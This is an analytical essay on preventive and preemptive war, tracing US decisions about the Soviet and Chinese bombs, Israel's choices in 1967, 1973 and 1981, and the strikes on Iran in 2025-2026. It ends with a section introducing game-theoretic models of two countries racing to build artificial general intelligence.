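
In January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the team that wrote it between February and April, as *America's Cold Warrior* recounts. In the resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68* (1950), Nitze's team accepted nearly every premise of the case for preventive war. *NSC 68* described a Soviet government bent on world domination and a worsening American military position. It warned that a disastrous situation might arise in 1954, when the Soviet Union would probably have a substantial stock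 of bombs, and that American independence could be at stake.

Nitze's team then considered deliberately starting a war and rejected the idea. Supporters argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and had held back its armies only because that suited it. Some added that democracies would never mobilize properly without a war, which the team called a powerful argument. But the team estimated that atomic attacks alone wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. Western Europe, which the war was supposed to save, would be ruined.

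The team also thought a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". It thought most Americans would probably support the war once it began, but many would doubt that their government had honestly tried to reach a settlement. Even more people in allied countries would doubt it, which would make it hard to build a stable order after a victory. The team wrote that these considerations ruled out an attack unless a Soviet blow was already on its way or about to land. It therefore rejected preventive war but still allowed a preemptive strike, and it wanted American forces to be alert enough to hit first, if they could, once an attack was coming.

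An ultimatum would have been a middle course between war and waiting, but NSC 68 records that the United States was not prepared to threaten the Soviet Union with its atomic superiority. The paper also did not treat war as certain. It judged that Soviet leaders probably did not intend to start a war at the time, and it raised concern about miscalculation on both sides.

NSC 68 instead recommended a rapid military and economic build-up to postpone the dangerous date of 1954. In the arithmetic above, this raises the later chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5. The United States could afford the build-up. The team put American output in 1949 at $255 billion and Soviet output at about $65 billion, and the Americans were spending only 6 per cent of theirs on their armed forces. Unlike the German government before 1914, Truman's was able to raise the money, once North Korea had invaded the South in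 June 1950.

The Korean War brought calls for preventive war into the open. The United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while the Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling weapons into harbours. In August 1950, Truman's navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites if ordered to. Truman told the country on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

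### Eisenhower and the cost of waiting

In *A "Wasting Asset"*, his study of American strategy between 1949 and 1954, Trachtenberg argues that these men's preventive-war thinking was common inside the government, and that officials followed the shifting nuclear balance closely. He thinks American weakness made Washington cautious early in the Korean War, and that the build-up made it bolder by 1953. So the build-up, which Nitze's team had offered as an alternative to war, also made war look more practical for a time.

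Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and held an exercise called Project Solarium, in which three teams argued for different policies towards the Soviet Union. One team, Hudson writes in *Solarium at 70*, studied how to "roll back" Soviet gains by means including military and covert action. The teams briefed Eisenhower on 16 July. After the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of being permanently ready for a surprise attack might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. If it came to that, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment.

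This is close to Powell's second motive, in which a state fights because the continuing cost of deterrence is too high. Eisenhower made deterrence cheaper. Slantchev (2014) explains in *National Security Strategy* that Eisenhower's "New Look" replaced the big conventional build-up of NSC 68 with smaller forces that relied on nuclear weapons. This policy had its own dangers, but its lower cost weakened the argument that the United States had to fight soon or go bankrupt.

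In the spring of 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this went against the country's founding principles. That June, Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do if they won such a war and faced a starving, ruined region from the Elbe to Vladivostok with no government. At the end of the year, his administration's review of basic policy ruled out preventive war and any act meant to provoke one. Like Nitze's team, Eisenhower was still willing to strike first if a Soviet attack was about to begin.

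By then the United States had well over a thousand bombs, and the balance was about as favourable to it as it would ever be. The Soviet Union was catching up, and everyone in the debate knew it. Eisenhower's question about the Elbe concerned the other number in the example, the losses from war. Hydrogen bombs had greatly increased those losses, even for the winner.

### The plans against China

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, write that a second crisis in 1958 and the arrival of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan made him more certain of that decision. The United States had put those weapons there to restrain China. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department study of October 1963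 recognized that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack.

President Kennedy was more alarmed, and one adviser recalled that he expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be intolerable and that the United States should be ready to act unless China stopped. William Foster, who ran the arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear plants.

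Kennedy reached this view before anyone had analysed in detail what a Chinese bomb would change or what an attack would achieve. His advisers spent months on ways to stop the bomb before they looked closely at what would happen if China had it. Nicholson had made much the same omission over the Seistan railway.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to make China give up nuclear testing. It ran from propaganda and blockade to sabotage by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air strikes, and the use of a nuclear weapon on a single target. Curtis LeMay, the air force general who signed the covering memorandum, had a reputation as the most warlike officer in the country, but he called the use of overt force unrealistic. He warned that China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it, and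 that an American attack could bring retaliation and a wider war. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether an attack led to that wider war or to a quick Chinese surrender.

### The approach to Moscow

Kennedy had reason to hope for Soviet help against the Chinese bomb programme. Moscow had stopped assisting it, and the two communist governments were quarrelling in public. In May 1963 Bundy suggested to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that they talk privately about the Chinese bomb. Dobrynin changed the subject to American plans for a NATO missile force that would give West Germany a share in nuclear decisions. A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, drafted a paper proposing a series of steps, from Soviet persuasion to joint American and Soviet air strikes. He thought the United States would have to drop or change the NATO force to get Soviet agreement to the strikes. Kennedy was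 willing to consider doing so, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said the allies were too deeply involved in the force.

In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. He told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because those without them shouted the loudest. He may not have believed this, but he had other reasons to refuse. A Chinese delegation had just broken off talks in Moscow, and Burr and Richelson think he could not have survived politically after discussing an attack on a fellow communist country.

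The Americans then looked at acting without him. At the end of July 1963 the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to delay the Chinese programme as long as possible with conventional bombs. They finished it in December, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, had come to Washington and proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as distant as Baotou without being shot down. He had approved the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and said he did not want another operation based on hope.

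### Deciding to live with a Chinese bomb

In 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, analysed what a Chinese bomb would change, which nobody had yet done. He concluded that it would not alter the balance of power in Asia. American forces could reach China but China could not reach the United States, so Chinese leaders would use nuclear weapons first only if their own territory was under serious attack. Even intercontinental missiles, he concluded, would not remove this "basic asymmetry". He expected China to gain some political influence over its neighbours, which the United States could offset by reassuring its allies. Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy, saw at once that if China would stay cautious, there was less reason to attack it.

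Robert Johnson's second study, in April 1964, examined an attack on China's nuclear plants. He wrote that bombing them would take too many flights, and that the United States had no agents in China who could do the job on the ground. A hundred Nationalist saboteurs could badly damage one site but not destroy it, and hitting several sites at almost the same time would be harder still. The Americans also might not have found all the plants. Even a successful attack would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson granted that an attack would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's.

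George Rathjens, an arms control official, thought this too relaxed. In December 1964 he argued that the United States had more to lose than China if each could destroy two or three of the other's cities, and that Robert Johnson had undervalued the effect of a strike on other countries tempted to build bombs. The second point was serious, since Washington soon had reports that leaders in both India and Japan were considering nuclear programmes.

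On 15 September 1964 the chief advisers to Lyndon Johnson, president since Kennedy's assassination, agreed that it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking China's nuclear plants if war broke out with China for some other reason, and they wanted to ask Moscow again about a joint warning or even joint action. Johnson approved. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance for either of their countries.

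China exploded its bomb on 16 October. Radioactive debris showed that it contained uranium, although American analysts had insisted for years that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium. They had mistaken a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They had also believed the uranium plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, but it had been producing material for a bomb since January. As late as August they had predicted that China would not test before the end of the year.

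Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that a stronger state that can see whether a rival is building a bomb can deter it from starting by threatening to destroy the programme. The commitment problem should therefore lead to war only when some of the programme is hidden. China hid its programme well, but the United States also never made a clear threat. In September 1964 William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, suggested that Rusk hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help the Chinese prepare and give them a public justification for the bomb.

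### Why no president attacked

Before 1950 the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, which would be enough to explain Truman's restraint in those years. His restraint therefore doesn't show whether he would have attacked with a larger stockpile. A shortage of bombs can't explain Eisenhower's restraint, because he had enough and still chose not to strike first.

Poor intelligence also made a strike likely to fail, but it could restrain leaders only if they knew it was poor. Robert Johnson knew that the Americans might have overlooked some targets, and he counted this against an attack. Nobody in Washington realized that the site at Baotou they had identified as a reactor was something else, so that mistake could have ruined a strike but gave no one a reason to decide against it.

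The Soviet army in Europe could not have stopped American bombers, but it could have retaliated against America's allies there. A president who cared less about them might have accepted that. The Americans therefore had a choice about whether to be deterred, though few leaders in their place would have chosen differently. China had no comparable leverage over the United States. It could threaten Taiwan and the American bases in Asia, but the potential losses were smaller and less certain, which left more room for argument about whether to strike.

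A moral objection would be the best proof of free choice if a president had refused a strike that he expected to succeed with few losses, but no president had that expectation. Nitze's team made a military case as well as a moral one, and part of the moral case was practical, since it concerned what allies and voters would think. The moral objections probably still had some influence. Truman disowned Matthews and the air force removed Anderson during a war that was going badly, even though a vaguer response might have frightened Moscow more.

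The belief that the United States could live with the rivalry is better evidence that it had a choice. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson faced the same Chinese programme with much the same bombers, but Kennedy called the result intolerable and Johnson put up with it. If the coming shift in power had forced the United States to strike, it should have forced both presidents. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits Robert Johnson's study in its title, which is probably too generous, because Kennedy probably never saw his work and Lyndon Johnson received only summaries. Lyndon Johnson was also campaigning as the peace candidate against Barry Goldwater, and he wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. Burr and Richelson can't say how much the election mattered, but they note that it didn't stop him from approaching Moscow.

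Both presidents wanted to know whether the Soviet Union would join or permit an attack, and both times it declined. We don't know what they would have done if it had agreed, which is a reason not to give the Americans too much credit for restraint. In August 1969, during fighting on the Chinese border, the Soviet government threatened to attack China's nuclear plants, five years after Dobrynin had called the weapons unimportant. It did not attack either. President Richard Nixon thought China's nuclear potential made better relations necessary, and he went to Beijing in 1972.

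## Israel's decisions in 1967, 1973, 1981 and 2025

The American presidents who considered a preventive attack all decided against it, but Israel's governments have chosen both to attack and to wait. Israel struck first against Egypt in June 1967, let Egypt and Syria strike first in October 1973, and bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and in Iran in 2025. Israel is small, with little room to retreat, and its army relies on reservists who must leave their civilian jobs to fight, so its leaders had better reasons than most to say they couldn't wait.

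### The weeks before the Six-Day War

In mid-May 1967 the Soviet Union wrongly told Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Israel was massing troops against Syria. Nasser moved his army into the Sinai desert, up to the Israeli border, and had the United Nations peacekeepers there withdrawn. On 22 May he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran, the sea passage to the Israeli port of Eilat. Israel had said since 1957 that it would treat a closure as grounds for war.

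In 1967 Israel called up its reserves and then attacked. *Striking First: A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities*, by the political scientist Richard Betts (2003), considers this the only clearly justified preemptive war he can find, and gives two reasons why Israel couldn't wait behind its defences. With the borders Israel had then, an Arab offensive might have cut the country into pieces. Israel also had to mobilize its reserves fully to match Arab numbers, and it could not do so for long without risking economic collapse. Egypt had a large standing army, so waiting cost it much less.

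Surprise also gave the attacker a large advantage. On the morning of 5 June, almost the whole Israeli air force attacked Egypt's aircraft, which stood unprotected on their airfields, and destroyed most of them in about three hours. Israeli ground forces then took Sinai under little threat from the air, and the war ended after six days. Israel's own airfields were few and close to its enemies, so an Egyptian surprise attack might have done similar damage. By Schelling's rule for when to strike, even a moderate fear of attack was a good reason to go first.

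Yet the cabinet waited almost two weeks after Nasser closed the straits. The foreign minister, Abba Eban, went to Paris, London and Washington to ask for help. President Lyndon Johnson wanted time to organize an international fleet that would sail through the straits. He also told Eban that American intelligence unanimously expected Israel to win even if Egypt attacked first. On the night of 27 May the ministers split evenly over whether to go to war, and the next day they agreed to wait.

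Israel's alternatives to war then got worse. Jordan signed a military pact with Egypt on 30 May, and few countries offered ships for Johnson's fleet. Moshe Dayan, who favoured an attack, became defence minister on 1 June. The head of Israel's foreign intelligence service returned from Washington believing that the Americans would not try to stop a war. The cabinet voted to attack on 4 June, three days before an Egyptian vice-president was due in Washington for talks.

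Whether Egypt meant to attack is still in dispute. Betts thinks the closed straits and Arab leaders' threats were as good as evidence of a coming attack ever gets. Egyptian commanders had planned an attack for late May, which Nasser called off after Soviet and American warnings. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Egypt also had plans during the crisis to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site. But in early June Nasser told his generals to expect an Israeli attack and to absorb the first blow.

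Some Israelis who took part in the decision later doubted that an attack was coming. Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff in 1967, said in 1968 that Nasser had not wanted war and that the two divisions he sent into Sinai on 14 May were too few for an offensive. But Rabin's argument applies only to the first deployment, since Egypt sent several more divisions afterwards. Menachem Begin, a minister in the 1967 cabinet, said in 1982 that the Egyptian concentrations did not prove Nasser was about to attack. "We must be honest with ourselves," he said. "We decided to attack him." By then Begin was prime minister and defending his invasion of Lebanon as a war of choice, so he had a motive to describe 1967 the same way.

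If Johnson's intelligence was right, Israel could have survived an Egyptian first strike, though with many more deaths. It could also have reopened the question of the straits through the talks in Washington. But it could not keep its reservists in the desert indefinitely, or send them home while the Egyptian army stayed on the border. Waiting would therefore have hurt Israel even if Nasser never attacked, which gave it an additional reason to strike that Schelling's householder did not have.

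### Deciding not to strike in 1973

On the morning of Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, Israel's government learned from a highly placed Egyptian informant that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to mobilize fully and to bomb Syria first. Dayan, still defence minister, opposed the air strike and wanted a smaller mobilization. The prime minister, Golda Meir, approved a large mobilization but refused the strike.

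Meir explained that Israel might need help later in the war and would get none if it had fired first. She chiefly meant help from the United States, Israel's main supplier of weapons. She told the American ambassador that morning that Israel would not start a war and asked him to pass this on to Egypt and Syria. She knew the risks of the decision and said she made it with a heavy heart.

Golda Meir's decision not to strike first on 6 October 1973 is a good test of the claim that a government must strike if it is certain of being attacked. By Schelling's rule, a side that is sure of an attack should strike first whenever that is better for it than being struck. Meir was nearly sure, but she also weighed the American help that Israel would lose by striking. A strike would also have achieved less militarily than in 1967, because Egypt and Syria had since built concrete shelters for their aircraft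 and bought Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, and cloud would have limited a strike that day. Israel also held Sinai and the Golan Heights, captured in 1967, so an attack would begin much further from its cities.

The attack came at about two in the afternoon, four hours earlier than the informant had said, and most of the reservists had not reached the front. Fewer than 500 Israeli soldiers held the forts along the Suez Canal when the Egyptian army crossed it. On the Golan Heights, about 180 Israeli tanks faced about 1,400 Syrian ones. Israel eventually pushed both armies back, and from 14 October an American airlift replaced much of the equipment Israel had lost. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war, roughly three times as many as in 1967.

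It is hard to say how many of them a first strike would have saved. The strike Elazar wanted would have hit Syria only a few hours before the war began, and it would not have stopped the Egyptians at the canal. Mobilizing several days earlier would probably have helped more, without requiring Israel to attack anyone. Military intelligence had advised against mobilizing because it believed that Egypt would not fight until it had weapons that could reach Israel's airfields. The army had also raised its readiness that spring after an earlier warning, at considerable expense, and no war had followed. After a false alarm, commanders will ask for better evidence the next time, as Schelling's commanders did with their warning systems.

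### How rare preemptive wars are

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter searched the wars since 1816 for preemptive ones, meaning wars that broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He found only three, which Betts lists as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War. If arms races and mutual fear regularly forced governments to strike first, there should be many more.

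Reiter's definition depends on what the attacker believed, even if the belief was wrong. China feared that American forces would move against it once they reached the Yalu River, on its border with Korea, though Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. The First World War may not belong on the list, since Van Evera thinks it was preemptive only in small part and Lieber thinks it was not preemptive at all. Without that war, Reiter would have two cases in almost two centuries.

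A broader definition produces very different figures. In *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006), Dan Lindley examined 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon's time and classed between 19 and 33 per cent of them as preemptive or preventive. His best estimate was 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. The share was 15 to 18 per cent between 1815 and 1900 and 30 to 39 per cent after 1945. These figures are consistent with Reiter's because Lindley also counts preventive wars. Betts observes that preventive wars are common if we go by what attackers say, since most countries that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are preventing something worse.

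Besides the problem of attackers' explanations, any such count omits wars that leaders avoided. A government may have wanted to strike first but given up because its rival was on alert, or the rival may have stopped provoking it for fear of being struck. In either case, mutual fear would have influenced events without adding to Reiter's total.

Governments have also failed to strike when they had good grounds. Betts's example is the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor in 1941, which the United States could justifiably have attacked if it had found it. He still doesn't recommend preemption as a general strategy, because a mistaken strike in a case like the Cuban missile crisis could have been far worse than a missed opportunity. Reiter's count is good evidence that frightened governments usually choose not to attack first, but it doesn't measure how close they came to doing so.

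### The raid on Osirak

Israel's attack on Iraq in 1981 was preventive. Iraq had agreed in 1975 to buy a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France, and Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase a step towards an Arab atomic bomb. To delay the project, Israeli agents blew up parts for the reactor at a French factory near Toulon in April 1979, and they may have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun to operate.

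Begin, by then prime minister, said afterwards that if Israel had stood by, Saddam would have built several bombs and "another Holocaust would have happened". He also argued that Israel had to bomb the reactor before it started up, because attacking it later might spread radioactive material over Baghdad. But the heads of military intelligence and the foreign intelligence service had opposed the raid, and so had Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, whom Begin was about to face in an election. These men all wanted to keep Saddam from getting a bomb, but they disagreed about whether Israel had to act then.

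Ten years after his count of preemptive wars, Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, asked whether the raid had slowed Iraq down. He began with how much plutonium, the explosive material the Iraqis planned to use, the reactor could have made. A small, sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so each estimate implies a minimum waiting time:

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
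|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, late 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely, even if Iraq escaped all inspections. The CIA added that Iraq could have produced 10 kilograms of plutonium a year by surrounding the reactor core with a blanket of uranium, but would have struggled to hide it.

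Reiter thinks Iraq could not have made enough plutonium at Osirak without being caught. French technicians worked at the site continuously. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, would have sent inspectors every few weeks. Making enough plutonium for a single bomb would have meant moving heavy, highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France, the supplier, could have stopped deliveries.

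After the raid, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, later put him in charge of the programme and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq switched to enriching uranium, another way to make a bomb. It stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while work on the bomb continued elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their factories.

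The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on new Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed conclusion. In *Revisiting Osirak*, she writes that the raid started a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also left Iraq with a slower and more difficult technical route. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief for *International Security*, she adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain experience for a later reactor outside international control, not to make the plutonium for its bombs.

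Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what nuclear weapons programme Iraq had before the Israeli raid of June 1981. Reiter reports that Saddam directly ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several former associates accused of exaggerating. Even if Saddam gave the order, an organized programme may not have followed at once. Both find that Iraq tried much harder to build a bomb after the raid.

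Jeremy Tamsett, whose work Reiter discusses, makes the best case for the raid. He argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to turn to uranium enrichment, which its engineers failed to master, and he cites Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 as proof. The Duelfer Report, the American investigation of Iraq's weapons published in 2004, also attributed the switch to the raid, as Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) notes. Reiter answers that Iraq's engineers had not yet solved several problems they would have faced in building any bomb, whatever it was made of. He adds that enrichment was going better than Tamsett allows. By August 1990 Iraq had a working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and planned to build a thousand. Jafar expected enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

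Iraq never built a bomb because Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and an American-led coalition went to war with him. Israel could not have counted on this in 1981. If the raid kept the bomb from Saddam, it did so through a delay that mattered only because he later made the mistake of invading Kuwait. But Reiter's faith in inspections has a weakness too, because IAEA inspectors kept visiting Iraq through the 1980s and failed to notice a secret programme with thousands of staff. Inspectors might well have kept the reactor from being used for weapons while missing whatever Iraq was doing elsewhere. Betts finds it hard to tell whether the raid slowed Iraq's weapons effort or encouraged it.

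### When states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorized one that never took place, asked another country to help, or argued for one in private discussions. Their list avoids part of the problem with lists of wars because it includes attacks that governments decided against.

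Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear facilities, or consider attacking them, when the two countries had fought before, when the country building the facilities was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies. The link with past violence was strong. A 2020 reanalysis using their data and code reproduced their estimate of that link, which confirms the calculation but doesn't check how they classified the cases.

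Israel's differing responses to nuclear programs are the best evidence in any of these cases that hostility affects whether a government feels it must strike. The same reactor looks more dangerous when an old enemy has it. Fuhrmann gives the example of Algeria, which was unfriendly to Israel and may have wanted a bomb. Israel did not attack its reactors, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. In 1977 Israel asked Iran, then ruled by the shah, to join it in attacking Iraq's nuclear sites. The shah's government declined, but Iranian aircraft bombed and slightly damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran.

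Fuhrmann and Kreps found little statistical evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking, but Fuhrmann's account of individual cases includes several governments that held back for these reasons. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. The United States was willing to risk war with North Korea in 1994 but settled for an agreement that froze its nuclear programme for several years. The risk of retaliation or condemnation may matter most when a government that has already considered an attack must decide whether to go ahead, and a statistical test that groups considering an attack with carrying one out could easily miss this.

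In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but refused because of the political reaction it would cause. Israel destroyed the reactor that September. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted this raid and the one on Osirak as the only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941. All the others took place during wars or ongoing armed conflicts.

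Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that an attack on Iran was less likely than news reports suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. They also doubted that an attack would work. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their nuclear work at one site, but Iran had several, might have others that nobody knew about, and had enough trained people to rebuild them.

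The forecast held for thirteen years. By the time it failed, the relationship between Israel and Iran had changed. Iran fired missiles directly at Israel for the first time in April 2024 and again that October, and Israel bombed Iran in return.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build one within a year, perhaps within months. His government called the attack preemptive. By the usual definitions it was preventive, because Netanyahu described a weapon Iran might soon have rather than an attack it was about to make.

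Iran had come close to having the material for a bomb. The IAEA estimated that it held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A bomb needs about 90 per cent. A 2015 agreement, which President Donald Trump abandoned in 2018, had limited Iran to 3.67 per cent. But American intelligence agencies had reported in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said during the war that he had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Iran has always denied wanting one.

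Israel still had other options. American and Iranian negotiators had met five times that spring and were due to meet again on 15 June, though they were deadlocked over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in The Business Times, reports that inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost daily. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to see it the next day, but the bombing began first.

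Netanyahu's account makes it harder to believe that events forced him to attack that week. He said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, soon after Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, and had originally meant to attack by the end of April. Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence in October 2024. Iran's unusual weakness made an attack more attractive, but it also made Iran less dangerous in the meantime. Trump had a choice as well. Only the United States had bombs heavy enough to threaten the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. On 19 June he said he would decide within two weeks whether to join the war, and he sent the bombers two days later.

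Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. A preliminary American military intelligence report that leaked within days estimated a delay of only a few months. The head of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. These estimates partly measure different things, since a country can lose its large plants and still have enough uranium and equipment for a small secret one.

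### What followed

Iran stopped inspectors from visiting the bombed sites. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. By then inspectors had visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify where the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, or rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. It still didn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was.

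The governments that ordered the strikes also did not consider the problem solved. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and nuclear sites were among the targets. Trump again said the purpose was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The heaviest fighting died down in April, but negotiations over limits on Iran's programme never properly began.

In both the 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor and the 2025 attack on Iran, the attackers destroyed buildings but lost much of their ability to see what their enemy did next. Iraq had barely started in 1981, however, while Iran already had the uranium and the skills. Braut-Hegghammer warned in a 2011 policy brief that attacking a country that far along might lead it to build a bomb sooner. There is no public evidence that the 2025 attack has had this effect, but without inspections there might be none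 even if it had.

Iran now says that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. But the missing uranium gives the United States and Israel a reason to keep up the threat. Grossi has proposed small technical steps to let inspectors back in, much as Jervis recommends that rivals who don't trust each other split large deals into smaller ones.

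On 13 November 2026 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there was no further need for military action because economic pressure on Iran was so great. He also praised Trump for attacking, and said it would have been easiest to ignore the problem and leave it to the next president. Rubio was defending the war, but he was also acknowledging that Trump could have decided otherwise. Four days later American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site on Qeshm Island, in what a US official called self-defence, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The next day Bahrain's military said it had intercepted Iranian aerial attacks, and Kuwait's said it was countering hostile drones.

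## Models of two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence

Governments that considered bombing a rival's reactor could study earlier raids and wars. No race to AGI has finished, so researchers have built mathematical models of one. Most of the models are about premature deployment, not attacks. An unsafe AGI might ruin both countries, whoever built it. In some models this shared danger makes both countries careful, and in others it makes no difference, mostly because the modellers make different assumptions about what would happen if one side waited.

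### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster for everybody.

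For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4. The less capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

Enmity, written *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Because enmity is a single number, the model can't separate hostility towards the rival from the stakes a team sees in winning.

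Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, because the researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But with *n* teams it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

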